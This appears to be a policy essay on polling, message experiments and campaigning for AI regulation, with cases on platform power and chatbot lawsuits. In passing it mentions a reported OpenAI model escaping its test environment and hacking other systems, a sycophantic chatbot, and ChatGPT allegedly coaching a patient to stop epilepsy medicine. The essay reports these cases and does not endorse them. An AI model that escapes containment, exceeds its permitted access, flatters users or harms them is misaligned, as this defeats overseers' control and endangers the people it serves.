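Small differences in how a question is asked can change a poll result more than a year of events does. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent did. Quinnipiac reported no such option, which helps to explain why 34 per cent of its respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, while only 9 per cent of Gallup's said it does. Gallup also asked about society in general, whereas Quinnipiac asked about daily life.

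Offering respondents a list of reasons has a similar effect. Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72 per cent chose electricity costs. In the August survey, which asked people for their own reasons, 10 per cent singled out utility bills. Most opponents therefore accept the argument about costs when it is offered, but it is not what most of them think of first.

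Many people will also say they have no opinion if a poll offers that option. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89 per cent supported making companies publish safety test results and 11 per cent opposed it, leaving nobody undecided. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the company Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, and let them say they did not know enough, 56 per cent chose that answer.

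The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to avoid collecting poorly informed opinions by briefing people before it polls them. For its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults took part between 30 July and 7 August. They read a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed. The proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or health care, to pass a government test before use.

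Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against the tests convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. More people, between 77 and 84 per cent, found the arguments in favour convincing, including the central case for early regulation, that prevention is better than reacting after serious harm. In the end, 79 per cent supported the tests, compared with 81 per cent in a similar survey in 2024.

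This is some of the best evidence that people still support regulation after hearing the arguments against it, but it has limits. The figures imply that at least 36 per cent of people found arguments on both sides convincing, so respondents agreed with arguments readily. A page of balanced text is also a weaker test of support than months of advertising. And the proposal was about discrimination, security flaws and breaches of the law, which are present harms, so the result may not apply to rules meant to prevent a catastrophe.

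### Polls that campaigners pay for

Advocacy groups commission many of the polls that reach legislators. The American consumer group Public Citizen's memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of results and opens with the claim that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment. This claim goes well beyond most of the polls listed, which are about regulating AI or slowing it down. None of the polls included a question ranking AI against issues such as the cost of living.

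Polls on who should regulate AI can differ so much that a legislator who saw only one would be badly misled. The memo cites a poll for Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children's safety online, in which voters trusted the states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead, and Annenberg's full results show that only 15 per cent chose the states. The first poll asked whom voters trusted and the second asked who should lead, and a third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure.

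Two polls by the same firm can also produce different margins. In YouGov's own spring survey, 40 per cent of people opposed letting the federal government block state AI laws, 31 per cent supported it and 30 per cent were unsure. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, 57 per cent were opposed and 19 per cent in favour, according to Public Citizen. The institute's question was about putting the measure into a defence spending bill, which gave people a second reason to object.

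Some sponsored questions contain an argument or combine two ideas. Public Citizen describes a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 76 per cent preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks are so large. If the question gave that reason and none on the other side, it was closer to a test of a message than a measure of opinion. The institute's stated purpose includes educating the public about an "urgent need", but it publishes its methods and full results. Its *New Polling* (2026), for example, gives the dates, sample and weighting for a survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81 per cent think it essential or important for presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, but people who care only about jobs would presumably say yes.

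Polls by Quinnipiac, Annenberg and YouGov, which are not campaigning for AI rules, support the general finding of the sponsored polls. They found that between 68 and 75 per cent of respondents favoured more regulation or thought the government was doing too little. Readers can reasonably accept that range and discount claims of near-unanimity.

When Verasight asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for themselves, 43 per cent of respondents thought the rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies and 9 per cent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Another 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. Gailmard and Patty's model would predict this suspicion when voters cannot judge whether a rule is necessary. Campaigners therefore face a dilemma, because a company's support may help a bill through a legislature but make voters trust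 the bill less.

### Germany and the wider world

American polls mostly ask about regulation in general. In Germany, the research institute Forsa surveyed 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone for the federal government from 26 to 28 June 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so respondents already had a particular law to react to. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers help to predict others.

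Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on their political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's plan was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Whether they had heard of the plan depended mostly on how interested they were in AI and whether they sought information about it. The model cannot prove what caused what, partly because Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions of influence in advance. But the results are a warning for American campaigners that support which looks bipartisan when the question is "more regulation or less" could divide along party lines once voters associate a specific bill with one side.

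AI probably ranks low in open questions outside the United States too. Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. It surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). The main answers were about the economy, work, governance and safety (Gallup, *The World’s Most Important Problem*, 2026). Some people who answered "work" may have been thinking of AI, but the categories are too broad to show how many.

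## Randomised tests of messages and protest tactics

Polls can show that people who worry about AI want more regulation, but not whether a particular argument would persuade anyone else to want it. People who have heard the argument may differ in many other ways from people who haven't. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads the argument, so that any later difference in opinion between large groups probably comes from reading it.

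### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics say that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

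The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style consistent across stories. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

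Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall. In the first experiment, the extinction stories also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third. People who had read about extinction still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

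In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment did not replicate it, and the estimate there was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so a few chance results were likely. They fairly conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but a small effect on some measures remains possible.

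A more serious objection is that survey findings about attention may not apply to legislatures. A respondent can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a legislature has a limited number of hearing days and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

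Researchers can't randomly assign agendas to legislatures, so they would have to test this objection by tracking hearings, budgets and staff over time. Competition for legislators' time may also be weaker than critics fear, because one law on testing or incident reporting can cover both kinds of harm.

### What people want rules to do

Experiments can also vary the rule instead of the argument for it. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal randomly combined three features: whether it aimed at innovation or safety, whether it put governments or technology companies in charge, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing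 and in warfare, after reading a balanced description of the benefits and risks of each use.

People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but by margins only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was similar for all three uses of AI.

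Results differed more between countries. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Brazilians slightly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules and Americans had no clear preference between them, so support for international governance was weakest in the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

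Left-right ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred, although political leaning mattered in the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed. No party had proposed these hypothetical rules, so the experiment shows what people prefer before a political dispute begins. It also concerned uses of AI that already exist, so it is only indirect evidence about rules against an unprecedented catastrophe.

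### Testing the arguments

Telling Americans that AI would replace workers sooner generally did not make them more worried about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Campaigners often stress that a danger is close because they assume people ignore distant risks. To test this, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang split 2,440 American adults into four groups in March 2024. They told three groups that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The nearer dates also did not raise support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or providing a universal basic income.

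Taken together, the three messages raised concern about unemployment but did not change people's views on policy. Menon concludes in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". People may instead have disbelieved the dates. Either way, a campaign cannot assume that forecasting a nearer date will win more support.

A political argument had more effect in the experiment reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). In October and November 2024, 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read either nothing or a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation by an imaginary politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs and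 promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

The table shows the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant effect |
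| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise. The optimistic and balanced statements did have this effect, but the pessimistic statement, which most resembles what campaigners for regulation say, raised support for government action and had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

Support for individual policies on regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly and by similar amounts after all three statements, including the optimistic one. For these policies, raising the subject may have mattered more than which side the politician took.

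The messenger may also matter less than campaigners expect. In an online experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur and co-authors, negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Statements about expert agreement can help supporters of AI too. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which such statements increased support for AI with social benefits.

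### Which harms get people to act

Supporting political action takes less effort than campaigning for it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to find out which AI harms would move people to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately.

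*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the resulting trial, which the Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The Lab randomly assigned participants to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

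The ranking is useful evidence because the Lab assigned the harms at random. The scores are harder to interpret, because an index of this kind can make a modest difference look huge. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act, or that reading about extinction had a seventh of the effect.

According to the same post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions, and found that outrage was associated with wider sharing but not with more signatures. Both findings are correlations, so neither shows what would happen if a campaign deliberately made people angrier.

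Research on climate change suggests that future harms can motivate people to act. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that getting people to think about the future was the most effective type of intervention for motivating both individual actions, such as driving less, and collective ones, such as volunteering. Stressing how much good an action would do made it seem more worthwhile but did not reliably get people to take it. An AI campaign could similarly ask people to imagine their own lives after a disaster, though it would lack the real floods and heatwaves that help people picture climate change.

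### Studies without a control group

Some of the most widely cited advice on AI messages comes from weaker designs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

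This method ranks messages, but it cannot show whether any of them, even the top one, would change what people think or do. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. The mental health theme, for example, did badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. In the accompanying focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

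Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The study did not test any of these explanations. Several of the people who ran it work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which is a reason for caution, although the British trial also ranked extinction last. The findings are less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs ranked first in the American study but well behind environmental harms in the British one, though the American study had no environmental theme.

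A survey at Harvard University suggests that arguments about extinction from AI can be persuasive in person. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

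On average, those 89 people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded at 50.5 per cent before the event and 56.9 per cent afterwards. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the change looks larger because people had to choose from broad ranges. A third raised their estimate, 7 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, but none of the ten self-described experts did, and two of them lowered theirs.

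The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and 93 per cent already thought that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of the roughly 180 people who attended are missing from the results, and those who stayed to answer may have liked the talk more. Some may also have felt they ought to report greater concern after hearing Soares argue for it. Without a comparison group that attended a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the change came from his arguments. There was also no follow-up survey weeks later.

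*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The report recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving to emerging ones, and only then discussing catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

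In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The groups then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Many people were horrified, and most of them had never heard of the incident.

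The comparison between rounds fits the idea that people need an example before they take a danger seriously, but Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped, as could differences between the people in the two rounds.

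Engagious also never tested its recommended order against another one, so campaigners do not know whether putting jobs before catastrophe makes a difference. People supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a finding that may be more useful to campaigners. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

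### Extreme protest and radical groups

Some campaigners prefer disruptive tactics because a blocked road gets news coverage that a leaflet does not. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about or watched protests for causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. People supported the movement less when protesters used more extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of its cause. This seemed to be mainly because they considered the tactics immoral and no longer identified with the protesters.

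In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) report two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The moderate group was unchanged but looked more reasonable by comparison.

In these experiments, the benefit came from radical tactics rather than radical demands. The results suggest that one group's demand for a complete halt to AI development would not be enough to make a group asking for safety tests look moderate, contrary to a common argument in AI politics.

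The two papers are compatible if the public can tell the groups apart. Suppose a road blockade cuts support for the group responsible from 30 to 20 per cent, but raises support for a separate moderate group from 50 to 53 per cent. Researchers would find a backlash if they surveyed people about the blockaders, and a gain if they asked about the moderates. If a movement has no well-known moderate group, or if people think all its groups are the same, there will be only a backlash. Even when the moderates gain members and goodwill, the cause may lose support that it needs to win votes in a legislature.

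Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil repeatedly disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, and to support it more.

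The M25 study is more realistic than an experiment, but it had no control group that the protests could not have reached. People who started paying attention to climate news for some other reason might have become more aware of both organisations. The researchers included members of Social Change Lab, whose founder, according to Manifund, had worked extensively with the protest group Extinction Rebellion.

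Later research on disruptive protest has found small effects in both directions. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* measured how British people responded to a single news article and found weak average effects. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may reduce support for changing how people treat animals, at least in the short term.

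All of these studies concern causes the public already knew well. AI safety groups are less familiar, so people may find it harder to tell a moderate group from a radical one. Violence makes that confusion more damaging, so moderate groups have a strong reason to make clear that they had nothing to do with events such as the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### Lasting effects, opponents and action

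Most message experiments measure opinion within minutes. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between people who had read different statements. The test was demanding because the American presidential election and the fall of the German government came in between. But real campaigns also compete with such events, and they cannot make people pass a comprehension test, as the experiment did. If the effect of one message fades within weeks, repetition and timing may matter more than wording.

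Unfavourable effects can fade too. Social Change Lab cites other research of its own suggesting that the initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests does not last. A campaign that only surveys people soon afterwards could therefore overestimate both the damage done by a protest and the success of a message.

Opponents will also respond with their own arguments, and Battiston and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of the effect. It included a balanced statement that put the case for AI alongside the case against. This statement raised demand for government action by 4.0 points, about 60 per cent as much as the pessimistic statement alone, but it made people less willing to sign a petition. Hearing both sides may leave people in favour of action but less willing to take part themselves.

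Engagious also tested an opposing script and found that people did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious itself described the script as full of weak arguments, so the test provides little evidence of how a pro-safety message would fare against a strong opponent.

The widest gap in these studies is between what people say they will do and what they do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, 43 per cent of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, but about 3 per cent signed one. Inconvenience probably explains part of this gap, because participants could reach the petition only through a link at the end of the survey. Social Change Lab may have made signing easier in its British trial, where more than a quarter signed.

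*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured opinion and action separately. The 14,779 participants, all British adults, talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. With some of them, the chatbot argued for a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

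The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Combining all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two effects, but they compared only 15 sets of conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation.

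The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the increase in signatures came mostly from people who already had. This suggests that a campaign for AI rules could get more action by giving its many existing supporters something specific to do than by sending them more evidence of the danger. The evidence is limited, though, because these petitions were not about AI, the participants were paid for their time, and signing takes very little effort.

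## How software sold by firms differs

A company with an app can ask for political help more easily than a campaign group can. In July 2015, New York City was considering a limit on the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a view to its app that showed the long waits it predicted under the limit, with a button for emailing the mayor and council. The city shelved the plan within days.

Features like this might make software harder to regulate than factories or drugs. People usually make six claims to support this view, and each could be wrong.

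| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Users benefit directly, so a firm can rally them against rules | Users stay quiet or side with the regulator |
| A firm can patch a flaw and declare the problem solved | Rules follow even after the fix |
| Blame spreads across developer, deployer and user | People settle on one culprit quickly |
| The firm holds the evidence | Outsiders establish the harm themselves |
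| There is no plant for neighbours to oppose | Local groups organise anyway |
| The law treats software as a service, so victims have little leverage | Victims win judgments, settlements or new rights |

Even a claim that survives may not be special to software, because other powerful industries also have loyal customers and secrets.

### Consumers as allies

Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that firms will invest elsewhere. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) adds "platform power", which belongs to large firms, such as Amazon, Google and Uber, through which many people get goods, services and information. Politicians hesitate to regulate such a firm because they expect voters to punish anyone who interferes with an everyday service. This power requires that people both depend on the firm and love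 it. People depend on their electricity company but don't love it and are glad when the state restrains it, and they can do without Lego even though they may love it.

Uber told American cities that it stood for consumer choice against taxi monopolies. Its app then let riders object to a proposed rule by pressing a button. In Olson's terms, each rider had little at stake, but Uber made sure that taking part took almost no effort. Uber also controlled what the riders told politicians.

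This support did not last in New York. Drivers organised over falling incomes, and several killed themselves. In August 2018 the city council froze new ride-hailing licences, a limit that Uber's riders had delayed by three years.

Users help a firm most when they vote where the decision is made. Culpepper and Thelen contrast Uber with Airbnb, whose guests mostly live outside the cities where they stay. In New York, hotel unions, tenants and housing campaigners united against Airbnb, and it could not rally enough local voters to counter them. Airbnb then took its lobbying to the EU, where it could claim to speak for travellers across the continent.

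Popularity also matters less to unelected officials. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but restricted internet service in India and urged people to write to the telecoms regulator in support. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service in February 2016. Elected politicians can resist such campaigns too. Google used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, but parliament passed a version of the law in 2021.

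The most successful mobilisation of internet users was against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), an American copyright bill. It would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites that distributed pirated work. The film and music industries and many legislators from both parties supported it. On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia shut down for a day, and Google covered its logo and linked to a petition that gathered about seven million signatures. ProPublica, a news organisation, counted 31 declared opponents in Congress before the protest and 101 the day after. Congressional leaders shelved SOPA and its Senate counterpart that week.

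SOPA's opponents were also campaigning about a harm that had not happened, since nobody had yet lost a website to the bill. But the blackout let people experience an imitation of that harm for a day, and campaigners for AI rules have no similar way to demonstrate a catastrophe. The protest also had support beyond companies, as Wikipedia's volunteers voted for the blackout and civil liberties groups had opposed the bill for months.

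These cases show that firms can rally users, but not how often they succeed. Culpepper and Thelen chose them to illustrate a theory and acknowledge that platform power is too recent to test systematically. Users also do not necessarily oppose regulation. Most heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey wanted more of it.

Users can resist a company's own precautions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that critics had called too agreeable. Users who had grown attached to it protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. A rule that forced companies to withdraw a popular chatbot might therefore face opposition from users even if no company organised it.

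### What breaks the alliance

Culpepper and Thelen expect users to desert a platform when an issue directly sets their interests against the firm's, or when events lead them to think as citizens instead of consumers. Denmark is an example of users thinking as citizens. Taxi companies there drew attention to tax evasion by Uber drivers, and the largest union paid for comic videos about a man named Poul Uberman, whose enthusiasm for Uber was undermining the welfare state. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber closed its Danish service in April 2017, citing stricter taxi rules that political parties had agreed on in February. Parliament passed the rules that December.

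Edward Snowden's disclosures set users against the firms more directly. In June 2013 he revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Before the disclosures, the data protection law that the European Commission had proposed in January 2012 had attracted heavy corporate lobbying but little public interest. Press coverage rose sharply afterwards. An early draft of the law had limited the handing of data to foreign authorities. The Commission had dropped that limit, but the European Parliament restored it and approved its version of the law in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. The final General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, up from 2 per cent in the Commission's proposal.

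The disclosures strengthened a law that was already in progress, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. They were about government spying, while the law mostly regulates companies, so a scandal can evidently help a bill that addresses only part of what it revealed.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. In one American poll soon afterwards, 56 per cent of respondents named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second, with 5 per cent. That June, California passed a broad privacy law within a week of its drafting.

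A ballot initiative explains the law's quick passage better than the scandal does, although Culpepper and Thelen present the law as an early result of the scandal. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had begun the initiative in 2017 and gathered about 629,000 signatures. Technology and telecoms companies had funded a committee to oppose it. If voters approved the initiative, legislators would find it very hard to amend. Mactaggart offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawal, and both houses passed one unanimously that day.

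The scandal helped, since Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April, but the companies accepted the law mainly because the alternative was worse for them. Campaigners on a future risk can create similar pressure without waiting for a disaster if they have the money to collect signatures and live in a state that allows ballot initiatives.

Culpepper and Thelen doubt that angry consumers can restrain platforms for long, because consumers forget. They expect courts and competition authorities, which do not depend on consumers' approval, to do more.

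### Chatbots and bereaved families

Parents have turned many people against chatbot companies in a similar way. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Parents from both families testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. Because these parents were customers' families, the companies could hardly dismiss them as people who did not understand the products' users.

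Lawyers have helped to connect these families. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law brought several of the cases against OpenAI. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one by a Lebanese couple whose 15-year-old son had died in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the parents want damages and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe. A law firm that earns a share of any damages has a reason to look for more victims, which reduces the organising problem that Olson described.

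State laws followed quickly. California's first law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires them to disclose that they are not human and to direct suicidal users to crisis services. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes how Oregon and Washington built on it. By the middle of 2026, 11 states had such laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's governor had vetoed a similar bill.

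The rules have also become stricter. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The same set of bills limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New York followed in October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chatbots there may not pose as a child's friend or romantic partner, or encourage a child to keep secrets, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

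*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups called the New York law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. They have a point about the wording. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For instance, the law bans flattery, so a chatbot that praises a good essay might be breaking it.

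Ambrose (2026) makes a broader objection in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose sees a familiar reflex to protect children from each new technology, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could create conflicting duties without making children safer. Ambrose prefers targeted safeguards and parental controls to age checks and bans.

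Some critics have no stake in the industry. Hinduja co-wrote a national study in which nearly half of teenage users of conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026), Hinduja supports special safeguards for companion apps but wants Congress to narrow the GUARD Act's definition of a companion, which, as written, could also keep teenagers from general assistants that they mostly use for schoolwork.

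In Congress, the parents have made allies in both parties. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act, which would give parents control over children's accounts. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, thanked the "parent advocates" in the room, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists supporters ranging from the America First Policy Institute to the American Federation of Teachers. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on catastrophic AI risks, supported the Act too.

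Civil liberties groups disagreed. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that proposals like the CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy by encouraging age checks, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*. Fight for the Future, which helped organise the SOPA protest, feared that the wider package would let federal officials suppress lawful information about abortion and sex education. The House and Senate had also disagreed over how strict a related social media bill should be. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) quotes the bill's Senate sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, calling the House version "toothless".

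The families' campaign is good evidence that software companies lose public support when their products appear to have hurt children. It is weaker evidence about future risks, because the new laws mostly target the behaviour the families described.

### Patches and solved problems

A software company can change its product for every customer overnight. The parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case heartbreaking but said she had used a model the company had since discontinued. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI removed the model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the day after she died. Nobody had found her by then, so the removal was not a response to her death.

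OpenAI still faced lawsuits over the model after discontinuing it. The suit was one of several, and in October 2026 eight states sued the company under consumer protection laws.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows why officials should not simply accept a manufacturer's word that it has fixed a flaw. The machine relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had performed with hardware. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. According to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, could not reproduce an early accident and blamed a faulty switch. After a repair, the company announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

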